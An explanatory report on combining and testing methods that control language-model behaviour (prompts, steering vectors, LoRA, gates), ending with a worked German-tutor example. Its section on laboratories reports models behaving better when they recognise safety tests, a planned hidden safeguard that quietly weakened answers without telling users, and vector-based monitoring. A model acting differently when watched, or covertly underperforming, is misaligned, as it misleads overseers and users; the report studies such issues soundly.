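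Xu, Mei and colleagues also combined three vectors to try to shorten a model's reasoning. At each paragraph break, they added a vector for carrying out steps and subtracted vectors for reflecting on earlier steps and for changing approach. On the 1.5B model, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 79.6% to 82.3% with 40% fewer tokens. On a 7B model, it fell from 90.3% to 88.5% with 13% fewer tokens. They did not report results for each vector separately, so it is unclear whether all three were necessary.

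#### vLLM Hook and vLLM-Lens

vLLM Hook reached version 1 in November 2026. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, explain that each request can have its own steering method, vector, strength and layers, so one running model can serve users with different settings. They advise changing as few internal values as possible, because each change can slow the model down. The project's earlier page, IBM's *vLLM Hook*, listed attention control among its features. However, the built-in components of version 1 can only read attention, not change it, so using PASTA would require a new component.

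*vLLM-Lens*, from the UK AI Security Institute, is another add-on for vLLM. It works only on the residual stream, but it can spread a model over several machines, and its developers have run it on a model with a trillion weights. It can steer one request while reading the activations of another in the same batch. It was about 8 times as fast as Hugging Face's library in a test of reading activations from a 30B model, but its developers did not time steering.

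### Order and contribution

Miehling and colleagues suggest using their toolkit to study how the order of controls matters, but the toolkit applies controls in a fixed order, which makes this difficult. For example, a user might want to know whether a steering vector works better if it is made before or after fine-tuning. A standard pipeline always computes the vector on the fine-tuned model, so the user would have to prepare the other version separately. EasySteer gives more choice when two vectors act at the same token. The user can add them, apply them in sequence or give one priority, but has to test which rule works best.

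Even with complete results, it is hard to measure how much each control contributes. At a strength of 20, PASTA lowered truthfulness by half a point when used alone, but raised it by 7 points when added to DeAL with a lookahead of 20. DeAL raised truthfulness by 14 points without PASTA and by 22 with it. The toolkit's benchmark can run all four versions, but the user still has to decide how to divide the extra gain from combining the controls, a problem covered in the next section.

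## How should a combination be tuned and tested?

An operator should tune each control alone on one set of requests, then test the combination on requests not used in tuning. The test needs at least four versions of the model: one with neither control, one with each control alone, and one with both. A steering vector can have the right effect on average but the opposite effect on many individual requests. Settings that look good on ordinary prompts often have side effects or stop working when the prompt changes.

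### State the target and the prompt to beat

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) recommends that researchers state which properties a steered model's text must have for the steering to count as successful. In the paper's tests, contrastive activation addition did worse than earlier work had reported. A vague target like "friendlier" lets the operator pick whichever measure happened to improve. A specific target, such as "at least 80% of answers in German and under 60 words, with no more than two points lost on a mathematics test", makes it clear when a combination has failed.

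The baseline should be a carefully written prompt for the same target, since no activation method in SteerScope expressed its target more strongly than the prompt without doing more damage. The combination and the prompt both need scores for relevance and coherence as well as for the target behaviour. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched or beat prompting on personality traits, but its average relevance was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting baselines. Its coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting.

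If a language model rates the answers, people should rate a sample too. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) set their pass rules before seeing any results. Their automatic judge's agreement with three human raters was only 0.56, on a measure with a maximum of 1, so they did not base any verdicts on the judge.

### Choose where the steering vector comes from

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a steering vector depends on the text and token that its activations come from. The researchers kept everything else the same, including the methods for turning activations into a vector and the search over layers and strengths. The targets were 11 everyday concepts, seven styles or moods, refusal, and readable nonsense. An answer counted as a success only if it showed the target and remained normal, readable text.

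The table gives the average success rate over three models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

| Text the model read | Activation at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Request for the behaviour, no answer | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Request and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer alone | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Steering vectors worked best when built from activations at the last token of the request, just before the behaviour begins. Vectors built from answers alone worked worst, although answers show the behaviour most plainly. Ye and colleagues conclude that a useful vector captures what the model is about to write, and that activations recorded after the behaviour has appeared contain less of this information.

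Two further experiments support their explanation. In 16 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, vectors taken just before the answer worked far better than vectors from text that already contained the answer. In the second experiment, they took the vectors made from requests with answers and removed the part along the direction found just before the behaviour. Success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, so these vectors had worked partly because they contained that direction.

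The activation just before the behaviour also reflects the question and the unfinished sentence. For the concept "dog", one source text gave an instruction and examples about dogs, then ended with "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". Ye and colleagues ran the model again on the last exchange alone, which has no reason to lead to dogs, and subtracted:

$$\tilde{s} = s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{tail}}.$$

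With averaged vectors, this had a higher success rate than subtracting ordinary negative examples: 86% versus 60% on Gemma 2 9B, 55% versus 35% on Llama 3.1 8B and 73% versus 58% on Qwen2.5 7B.

These figures are each source's best result over many settings, so a single fixed setting would probably do worse. The advantage over averaged answers remained when the researchers chose settings on separate questions. They note that earlier work on persona vectors reached a different conclusion for a few traits. An operator could therefore start with the last token before the answer, as Kang and colleagues did for language and conciseness, and compare it with one other source.

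### Choose the layer and strength on separate data

Raj, whose limits on lost ability appeared earlier, used a procedure that an operator can copy:

1. Make a vector at every layer from one set of questions. For sycophancy, this set had 900.
2. On a second set of 300, try every layer at strengths of −1 and 1. Then try nine layers around the best one at strengths from −2 to 2, and keep the layer with the largest effect in the two directions together.
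3. At that layer, pick the most effective strength that keeps the loss on every ability test within the limit.
4. Fix both settings and test them on 300 new questions and on new ability questions. If they fail, report the failure and do not tune again on the same data.

Step 3 uses the pessimistic end of the uncertainty range, so a 1-point drop in accuracy with a margin of error of 1.5 points counts as a 2.5-point drop. That is within a limit of 3 points but not a limit of 1. A strict limit therefore needs a large ability test, because the margin of error on a small test would rule out nearly every strength.

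The behavioural effects carried over well to new questions, where the probability of the target answer rose by an average of 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the tuning questions. Free writing tests also found unfinished answers, a problem that multiple-choice questions could not reveal. In 12 of 288 sets of three answers, at least one answer had not finished after 4,096 tokens, and all 12 sets came from Llama 3.1 8B.

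#### Comparing with random directions

A steering vector may change behaviour just because it disturbs the model, whatever its direction. Raj compared each chosen setting with random vectors of the same length, which had almost no effect on average. But vectors of the same length can disturb a model by different amounts. Luo and colleagues instead adjusted each random vector until it changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts as much as the steering vector did.

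In Qwen3 14B, the vector against sycophancy had an effect of 4.23. None of the 320 random directions matched it, but 5% of them had effects of at least 2.35, more than half as large. It is therefore worth comparing a vector with random directions, especially when its effect is small.

### Compare neither, each and both

Calculating the angle between two steering vectors can't replace testing them together. Raj steered one behaviour and measured another in 1,176 cases. The cosine between the two vectors correlated at only 0.29 with the change in the second behaviour. When Raj ignored the signs of both quantities, the correlation was 0.04.

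The four-condition test measures the combination directly. Let $p_0$ be the success rate with neither control, $p_A$ and $p_B$ the rates with one, and $p_{AB}$ the rate with both. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the formula that medical researchers use for two treatments:

$$\text{interaction} = p_{AB} - p_A - p_B + p_0.$$

Zero means the effects are additive, and a negative number suggests interference. The same formula works with log-odds in place of each $p$. The two scales can lead to different conclusions, as this made-up example shows.

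| Condition | Success | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| A alone | 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| B alone | 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| Both | 94% | 15.7 | 2.75 |
| Both, if the effects simply added | 110% | 16 | 2.77 |

The effects add almost exactly in log-odds, where the interaction is only −0.02. Exact addition would give odds of 16, or a success rate of 94.1% instead of 94%. In percentage points, the interaction is 94 − 80 − 80 + 50 = −16, which looks like serious interference, but an interaction of zero would require an impossible success rate of 110%.

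A report of "no interaction" must therefore state the scale used. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that when two factors both affect an outcome, their effects interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. Log-odds are suitable for testing whether two controls disturb each other, because the effects of examples and steering vectors add on that scale in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments. To decide whether the second control is worth having, it makes sense to measure its effect in percentage points. In the example, B adds 30 points alone but only 14 when A is already on.

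*Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* notes that some interactions disappear when results are expressed on another scale. Other interactions cannot be removed this way. For example, if the success rate with both controls were 70%, B would help when used alone but do harm when added to A. Switching from percentages to log-odds would not remove this conflict, because log-odds rise whenever percentages do.

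#### How many requests the test needs

An interaction estimate combines the random error of four measurements, so it needs more data than a simple comparison. With 100 different requests in each condition, the 95% margin of error in the example is about 16 percentage points, or 1.15 in log-odds, so the apparent interference of −16 points could be mostly chance. About 1,000 requests per condition would reduce the margin to 5 points. Using the same requests in all four conditions usually reduces the error too, because differences in difficulty between requests largely cancel.

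#### Dividing the credit

The four results also make it possible to divide the gain fairly between the controls. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what a control contributes when it is added first and when it is added last. In the example, each control contributes 30 points when added first and 14 when added last, so each gets credit for 22 of the 44 points.

In IBM's truthfulness test, the best combination, PASTA with DeAL, gained 21.6 points. PASTA lowered the score by 0.6 points on its own and raised it by 7.2 when added to DeAL, so its share of the gain is the average, 3.3 points. DeAL's share is the other 18.3. These shares only divide up the gain, and removing PASTA from the combination would lower the score by 7.2 points, not 3.3.

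### A four-condition test of prompting and steering

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, ran all four conditions with a prompt and Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Auto Steer selects which sparse autoencoder features to change based on a written description of a behaviour. The researchers tried 14 behaviours, such as being humorous or concise, on 171 MMLU questions. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer out of 5 for how well it showed the behaviour and, separately, for coherence.

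| Model | Measure | Neither | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

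Testing the combination on only one model would have given the wrong impression of its effect on the other. It raised the smaller model's behaviour score by 1.08, more than the 0.76 expected from adding the separate effects, but raised the larger model's score by only 0.24, half as much as Auto Steer alone.

Someone who looked only at behaviour would choose the combination for the 8B model and lose 13 points of accuracy compared with the prompt alone. Adding the prompt to Auto Steer recovered some accuracy on both models. The loss of accuracy also depended heavily on the behaviour. On the 8B model, Auto Steer left accuracy at 60.8% for concise answers but cut it to 24.7% for educational ones. Sprejer and colleagues tested only one Auto Steer setting per behaviour, so weaker steering might have reduced accuracy less.

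### How quickly the tests multiply

Four controls with five settings each give 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 combinations. Testing each combination on 200 requests takes 125,000 answers, before any test of side effects. Combinations also multiply quickly within a single prompt. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a design with three formats, three personas and three levels of urgency, which takes 27 conditions.

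Tuning four controls one at a time and then testing them together takes 33 runs, whereas trying every combination of five settings per control takes 625. If "off" is one of the five settings, tuning takes 17 runs: one with every control off and four for each control. The operator then fixes the chosen settings and tests every on-or-off combination on new requests, which takes another 16 runs.

This shortcut can miss a good combination, because the best strength for a control alone may be too high once others are active. The first-order analysis suggests that the interaction grows with the product of the strengths. A few extra runs before the final test, with all the strengths cut to three quarters or a half, are therefore worth adding. Finding a control's best strength takes more than two settings, since a control can work best at a middle strength, as PASTA did in IBM's test.

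When an operator applies changes one after another, their order also needs testing. Four changes to the weights can be made in 24 different orders, so the operator usually has to rule out most orders on practical grounds and compare only the remaining few.

### Look at individual requests

An average can hide requests on which a control does the opposite of what the operator wants. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made averaged-difference vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and tested them on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they fitted a straight line to the model's preference for the target answer as the strength increased. A downward slope meant that increasing the strength made the model favour the target answer less.

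On several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect for almost half of the questions. This was partly because some vectors worked better when the target answer was "A" rather than "B", or "Yes" rather than "No". The problem occurred even though the researchers had balanced these labels when they made the vectors.

Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well with the ordinary prompt usually still worked, with a correlation of 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen, but the average effect was smaller. The vectors carried over best between prompts that already produced similar behaviour in the unsteered model, which is a problem for anyone who wants to produce a behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

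The models are old and the test used only multiple-choice answers, so the exact share of failures may not apply to free writing or to trained vectors with gates. Counting the requests that move in the wrong direction is still useful. If a control moves 60 requests by 2 points in the right direction and 40 by 1 point in the wrong one, the average gain is 0.8 points even though 40% of the requests got worse.

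### Test safety behaviours separately

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark presented at the ICML conference in 2026, measured how steering for one safety goal changes others. They used 18 datasets covering nine areas, including bias, hallucination, sycophancy and moral judgement. They applied five activation methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and summed up the unintended changes as

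$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}(\text{steered}_d - \text{unsteered}_d)^2}.$$

The sum covers the $n$ datasets outside the steered area. Squaring prevents changes in opposite directions from cancelling. If one score rises by 3 points and another falls by 4, the ordinary average is −0.5, but the entanglement is 3.5.

Losses were largest, at up to 76%, for social behaviours such as sycophancy and trying to keep a user chatting. Steering against hallucination shifted the political opinions Gemma agreed with to the left and those Llama agreed with to the right. Average entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2%, so a reasoning test would have missed most of these changes.

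That result seems to conflict with the large losses Sprejer and colleagues found on MMLU. One likely reason is that Siu and colleagues normally rejected any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a KL divergence of 0.1. When they dropped this filter, steering became more effective for two of the three goals, but entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only when a prompt resembled the target cases gave a better balance for those two goals. It did worse for bias, because bias questions resembled ordinary instructions and steering switched on too often.

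Steering for a harmless purpose can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found this in three models with steering that did not target refusal. They also restored refusals to roughly their original level or higher while keeping most of the steering's intended effect. The audit of preventative steering found large changes in refusal that a general knowledge test did not reveal. Every combination therefore needs a refusal test, whatever its purpose. The test should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model can also become too cautious.

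### Change the prompt without retuning

Users word their requests in ways that no tuning set covers. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests each steering method at one fixed strength, chosen on separate data, and applies three pass-or-fail checks. A method must control the behaviour by a large enough margin and consistently enough, and it must preserve the model's general abilities. Its control must also persist when the prompt adds a role, uses a different template or encodes the text in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits.

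Their summary for refusal covers two methods on four models. None of the eight method-model pairs passed the first check. Contrastive activation addition passed the second on all four models, while inference-time intervention passed it on none. Only contrastive activation addition on Gemma 7B passed the third. These verdicts depend on where the researchers set the pass marks, since contrastive activation addition did move every model towards the target.

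One weakness of the third check is that with Base64, nearly every score fell to about 0.5, which is what guessing between two answers would give. The models may have been unable to read the questions, in which case the result is weak evidence about steering.

The check also divides the steered model's score under the changed prompt by its score under the ordinary one, and both scores include what the model would have done without steering. On hallucination questions, Llama 2 7B Chat gave the target answer a probability of 0.59 without steering and 0.78 with it. Adding a role to the prompt reduced the steered figure to 0.67, so 86% of the control remained by Ding and colleagues' measure. If the unsteered figure stayed at 0.59 with the role added, the gain from steering fell from 0.19 to 0.08, a loss of more than half. Running the unsteered model on the changed prompts would show how much of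 the gain remained. The four-condition test can include this run if the changed prompt is its second factor.

### A short checklist

1. Write down the target, the largest acceptable losses and the scale for judging interactions before running anything.
2. Write a good prompt for the same target and keep it as the baseline.
3. Try making the steering vector from the last token before the behaviour begins.
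4. Choose layers and strengths on data that you will not use in the final test, and compare the vector with random directions that disturb the model equally.
5. Test neither control, each alone and both on the same new requests, with enough of them to detect the interaction you care about.
6. Try the combination at lower strengths, and in another order if it changes the weights more than once.
7. Count the requests that moved the wrong way, and read some complete answers.
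8. Test general abilities, social behaviours, refusals of harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones.
9. Reword the prompts without retuning, and run the unsteered model on the same versions.
10. Repeat the tests after changing the model, because the same combination can behave differently on another one.

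## Which combination suits which situation?

A written prompt is the best first method in most situations, including when several format rules apply and when very few examples are available. The two main exceptions are a trait that users must be able to turn up and down, which calls for a steering vector, and fine-tuning on data that may teach an unwanted trait, which calls for steering during training. What to add next depends on which requirement the first method fails to meet.

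### Eight criteria for comparing methods

Ostermann and colleagues use eight criteria to compare ways of adapting a model. They give a plus when studies commonly demonstrate the quality, a minus when studies regularly report a limitation or a high cost, and a 0 when the evidence is mixed or thin.

| Criterion | Meaning | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Averaged-difference vectors | Trained activation edits |
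|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | results stay stable when similar requests vary | 0 | + | + | + | + |
| Generalisation | the change carries over to new tasks and settings | 0 | + | + | 0 | + |
| Specificity | other behaviour stays as it was | 0 | − | 0 | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | training and use take little computing power | + | − | + | + | 0 |
| Data efficiency | a few examples are enough | + | − | 0 | + | 0 |
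| Composability | several changes work together | + | − | + | 0 | 0 |
| Usability | people can easily apply and check it | + | − | − | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | people can easily remove or adjust it | + | − | + | + | + |

Ostermann and colleagues ran no new experiments for these ratings. They drew on published results and call the ratings "indicative rather than definitive".

Some of the ratings are based on measurements. Averaged-difference vectors get a plus for data efficiency because performance levelled off after about 80 to 100 pairs of examples. They get a plus for specificity because steering lowered MMLU scores by only 2–4%. Prompting gets a 0 for reliability because rewording a prompt or reordering its examples changed the results in several studies.

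Other ratings are judgements. Ostermann and colleagues give prompting a plus for composability because instructions combine naturally in a text, but they cite no study. Their usability ratings mostly reflect how much equipment and expertise a method seems to need. They consider reversibility too obvious to need much testing, but their minus for full fine-tuning is debatable. They write that undoing it requires retraining from the base model, yet a developer who kept the original weights can load them again.

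SteerScope's results on side effects cast doubt on the plus for specificity given to both kinds of activation steering. LoRA's plus for composability also looks too generous, because merged adapters did so badly on unfamiliar combinations of rules. The ratings are a better guide to practical matters, such as what an operator can switch off, than to which method will work best.

Ostermann and colleagues recommend changing the weights when an adjustment should last and apply everywhere, prompting for quick experiments, and steering activations when an adjustment is temporary or conditional. This is sensible advice about how far an adjustment should reach, but operators also have to consider what access and data they have and what kind of behaviour they want to change.

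### Six situations

#### A closed model behind an API

Many developers can use a model only through an API. They usually can't change its weights or activations, so prompting is their first option. SteerScope's results suggest that they lose little by relying on prompts when they need only one behaviour.

If the prompt falls short, the next step is to add a few worked examples, since they gave most of the available gain on SteerEval's broader targets. After that, the developer can check each answer with a program or a second model and ask again when an answer fails. If 80% of answers pass and the attempts are independent, one retry raises the pass rate to 96%. The real gain will be smaller because some requests are harder than others and fail repeatedly. Some companies also let developers fine-tune closed models, which is how researchers trained GPT-4.1 in the inoculation experiments.

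#### Several checkable format rules at once

Written instructions should again come first, followed by a program that checks every rule. Steering vectors are a poor choice here. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), which studies steering along a single direction, reports that steering toward fine-grained concepts still performed well below prompting after a long search for good settings.

An operator who often needs the same rules on an open model can add trained steering tokens to the instructions. Radevski and colleagues found that this raised Qwen3 14B's success on unfamiliar pairs of rules from 72.2% to 78.3%. With three rules, it also cut the gap between the best and worst ordering of the rules from 11.2 points to 6.2.

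The "and" token is worth training. On Qwen3 8B, putting the model's ordinary vector for the word "and" between the tokens gave 66.4% success on unfamiliar pairs of rules, compared with 76.9% for the trained version. Pairs are enough to train it, since adding combinations of three rules to the training data lowered the 14B model's success on unfamiliar combinations of three from 68.0% to 63.9%.

#### A language and a tone together on an open model

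Joint gates score best on average for this kind of combination. For German paired with each of 14 behaviours, *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* reports 85.1 for joint gates, 76.5 for prompting and 57.2 for constant strengths. But refusals of the harmful behaviours lower prompting's average here too, so the scores for single styles, averaged over nine models, better show how well a prompt handles tone.

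| Style | Prompt | Constant strength | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 99.2 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| Informal | 41.5 | 48.1 | 15.4 |
| Humorous | 83.9 | 61.5 | 75.8 |
| Serious | 98.2 | 96.5 | 97.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 95.0 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| Final answer only | 76.3 | 50.5 | 54.9 |

The prompt averages 82 over these six styles, compared with 74 for constant strengths and 72 for gates. An operator should therefore start with a prompt and train joint gates only if prompting keeps failing to produce the combination. The gain from joint gates depends on which attributes are combined. On Aya Expanse 8B, joint gates scored 81.3 and prompting 70.3 when the targets were a language, formality and truthfulness. When the third target was harmless, non-toxic text instead of truthfulness, both methods scored almost 100.

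#### A trait with an adjustable level

A steering vector is most clearly useful when an operator needs to adjust how strongly a model shows a behavior, because the operator can change the vector's strength without rewriting anything. Fixed requirements can stay in the prompt. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* reports that vectors for broad concepts could match or beat prompting after a search for good settings. If a fixed vector controls the behavior too roughly, DIAL's add-on is a possible next step.

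The operator has to find the range of useful steering strengths by testing. In an October 2024 study of feature steering, Anthropic found that one range, from −5 to 5, preserved the model's abilities for every feature it tested. Raj later found that the usable strength depended on the model and behaviour, and was often zero. When stronger steering starts to damage the text, the operator can add a prompt for the same trait, which helped in the personality experiments.

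Offering several adjustable traits is harder than offering one. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) argues that steering a trait is not like moving a slider. It found destructive interference only when both traits in a pair responded readily to steering, while traits the models already showed by default stayed stable. An operator should therefore avoid adding a vector for a trait the model already has.

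#### Fine-tuning on data that may teach an unwanted trait

Preventative steering is a good first choice for developers who have access to the activations, because it let a model keep far more of its new knowledge than subtracting the vector at run time did. Developers who can only upload training data can use an inoculation prompt, but they have to test whether ordinary prompts bring the trait back.

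Stronger steering does not always make a model safer. In Tang and colleagues' tests of the hallucination vector on Llama, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell to 14.5% at a strength of 2.25, then rose to 22.0% at 3. The developer should therefore run refusal tests at several strengths. If too much of the trait remains, or if the model doesn't show the trait when prompted, the developer can next try a temporary adapter that already contains the trait.

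#### Very few examples

Prompting needs only a description, so it has the advantage when data is scarce. With 24 examples per concept, prompting still did better than A-PSR and much better than LoRA on SteerScope's 9B model. If the prompt doesn't work well enough, the operator can add the available examples to it.

A steering vector is still an option when real examples are scarce, because the automatic procedure for persona vectors needs only a description of the trait. A contextual gate can then improve the vector. *Contextual Gates* trained each gate on 60 sample answers, and used another model to write them for styles such as humour. The few real examples are more useful for testing the result than for training it, because generated answers may all share the same mistakes.

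### What each method costs

The table gives rough estimates of the resources needed to adjust one behaviour in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Storage is calculated at two bytes per number.

| Method | Context used | Training examples | Storage | Change to serving | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the whole instruction | none | under 1 KB of text | none | delete the text |
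| Steering token | one token | 50,000 | 8 KB | accept trained input vectors | leave out the token |
| Vector at one layer | none | about 80–100 pairs | 8 KB | change activations | set the strength to 0 |
| Gated vectors at every layer | none | 1,800 texts and 60 sample answers | 0.5 MB | change activations and compute gates | switch off the gates |
| LoRA of rank 8 on one square matrix per layer | none | 72 in AxBench | 4 MB | load or merge an adapter | unload or subtract it |
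| Full fine-tuning | none | 72 in AxBench | 16 GB | serve another model | load the original |

The LoRA figure comes from 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) numbers in each of 32 layers. Adila and colleagues likewise say that activation steering often needs about a tenth as many parameters as weight adapters. For a single behaviour, the difference between an 8 KB vector and a 4 MB adapter hardly matters. It matters more to a company that stores separate settings for each of a million users, which would take 8 GB with vectors and 4 TB with adapters.

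Prompting becomes more expensive as the number of requests grows. A 200-token instruction adds 200 million input tokens over a million requests. Many servers can cache the computation for a prefix that all requests share, which reduces this cost, but the instruction still takes up space in the context window.

Activation steering saves that context but needs a server that can change activations. *FineSteer* (2026) measured almost identical speeds for three elaborate steering methods, from 40.4 to 40.5 milliseconds per token. It didn't include the unsteered model in that comparison, so we can learn little from it about how much steering itself slows a model. Steering requests that don't need it can do much more harm than any delay. When the researchers removed the gate that picks which requests to steer, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95% to 34%, while its safety score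 stayed at 97%.

Training the gates for a single attribute took 248.5 seconds on one data-centre graphics processor. Most operators will probably spend longer writing test requests and reading the answers.

Switching a control off during a conversation also has a limited effect, because the answers the model has already written stay in the context and act as examples of the old behaviour. An operator who needs to avoid this can start a new conversation.

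### What laboratories have done

Anthropic announced the clearest plan to use several of these methods in a commercial product when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The plan was a safeguard against using the model to develop highly capable AI. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the launch, the safeguard covered requests such as designing training systems or chips for AI. It would make the model less effective on these requests through methods such as changing the prompt, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA. The wording doesn't make clear whether Anthropic would use more than one method on the same request.

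Anthropic would not have told users, unlike with the model's other safeguards. Its *System Card* estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours after strong criticism. Requests that trigger the safeguard now go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The episode therefore offers no evidence about how well the combination worked, but it does show a drawback that benchmarks leave out, which is that users can't detect a steering vector as easily as a refusal or a change of model.

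Anthropic has also steered models during safety tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They found that the model became more aware of evaluations during its later training, and that sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations became active more often. They then steered the model along those features. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a commentary, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0% without steering and 8% with it.

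*Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* quotes the Claude Opus 4.6 system card's description of a similar test, in which Anthropic suppressed internal representations of evaluation awareness and found a modest effect on its behavioural tests. But gentic.news reports that in a replication by the UK AI Security Institute, control vectors changed behaviour as much as vectors designed to target evaluation awareness. If so, a change under steering may come from the disturbance itself rather than from the model's beliefs about being tested, which is why comparisons with random directions are necessary.

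A vector can also be used to monitor a model without steering it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes detecting personality changes during training or in a conversation by measuring how active a trait's vector is. In one experiment, the researchers wrote system prompts that encouraged a trait to different degrees and measured how strongly each prompt activated the vector. High activity in a sycophancy vector could be a sign that the model is not answering a user candidly.

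### A German assistant that is brief and warm

Suppose a language school wants a practice assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B. Learners write in any language, and the assistant must give brief, warm answers in German without flattering them.

#### Setting the targets

The school wants at least 98% of answers in German and 85% within 60 words. It also wants 80% of answers to be warm and 80% of learners' mistakes corrected. Warmth and correction need separate tests because a single rating for friendliness would reward flattery. To test correction, the school collects messages in which a learner confidently states something false, and an answer passes only if it corrects the mistake.

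#### Writing the prompt

Kang and colleagues tried three wordings each for language and brevity, and "Answer in German" and "The answer should be brief" worked best. The school starts with these and adds a 60-word limit. It also asks for a kind tone, plain corrections and praise only for what the learner got right. German has an informal and a formal word for "you", so the school specifies the informal *du* in the prompt, which suits such details better than a vector does.

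A program checks each answer's language and word count, and asks for a new answer if either is wrong. Retrying may not be enough to get the language right. With questions in several languages, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 78.7 on German with a prompt, compared with 87.9 with a constant vector and 99.4 with a gated one. If many answers need a second attempt, the school should add the German gate. *Contextual Gates* trained its gate on existing translations, so this doesn't require new sample answers.

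The school keeps the word limit and the retry to make answers short. A conciseness vector might cut too much, as in the German answer that left out herd immunity.

#### Steering against flattery

Suppose the prompt meets every target except correcting mistakes. The school then makes a steering vector against sycophancy. The earlier experiment showed that such a vector can also remove warmth, so the school writes pairs of equally warm answers, one agreeing with the learner's mistake and the other correcting it. Most of the warmth should then cancel when the school subtracts one set's average activations from the other's.

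The pairs can be in English, because behaviour vectors made only from English text also worked in the gate experiments when the output was in other languages. The tests must still be in German, since steering can do more damage outside English. The school uses the prompt to set warmth, which avoids steering two overlapping traits at once.

The next table shows invented results on new requests. It assumes that the effects of the prompt and the vector add in log-odds.

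| Version | Warm answers | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 55% | 60% |
| Vector at full strength | 35% | 76% |
| Prompt | 88% | 76% |
| Prompt and vector at full strength | 76% | 87% |
| Prompt and vector at half strength | 83% | 82% |

The combination meets both targets at half strength, but at full strength it corrects enough mistakes and is not warm enough. With 500 requests, though, the margin of error on the 82% is about 3.4 points, so the true rate could be below 80%. With 2,000 requests, the margin falls to 1.7 points.

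#### If one vector is not enough

If no steering strength meets both targets, the vector probably acts in too many places. The school can train a gate to apply it mainly when a learner has made a mistake. If the school also uses the German gate, it should train the two gates together.

The school could also train a LoRA on short, warm German answers that correct mistakes. This makes sense if it always needs the same combination and has enough good answers. If the answers come from tutors who praise everything, the school can use preventative steering with the sycophancy vector while it trains the LoRA. After training, it should make a new vector from the fine-tuned model if it still needs one, and repeat the tests.

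#### Checking and running it

Before release, the school tests the model's general knowledge and checks that it refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones, all in German. It also tests reworded versions of the prompt and long conversations, in which the model might drift back into flattery. The vector stays on throughout each conversation, because learners who insist that they are right keep pushing the model towards agreement.

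Once the assistant is in use, the school can record how active the sycophancy vector is in each answer. Each week, a teacher reads 50 of the answers with the highest values and 50 chosen at random. If the first group contains no more flattery than the second, the measurement isn't helping to find flattery and the school can stop recording it.
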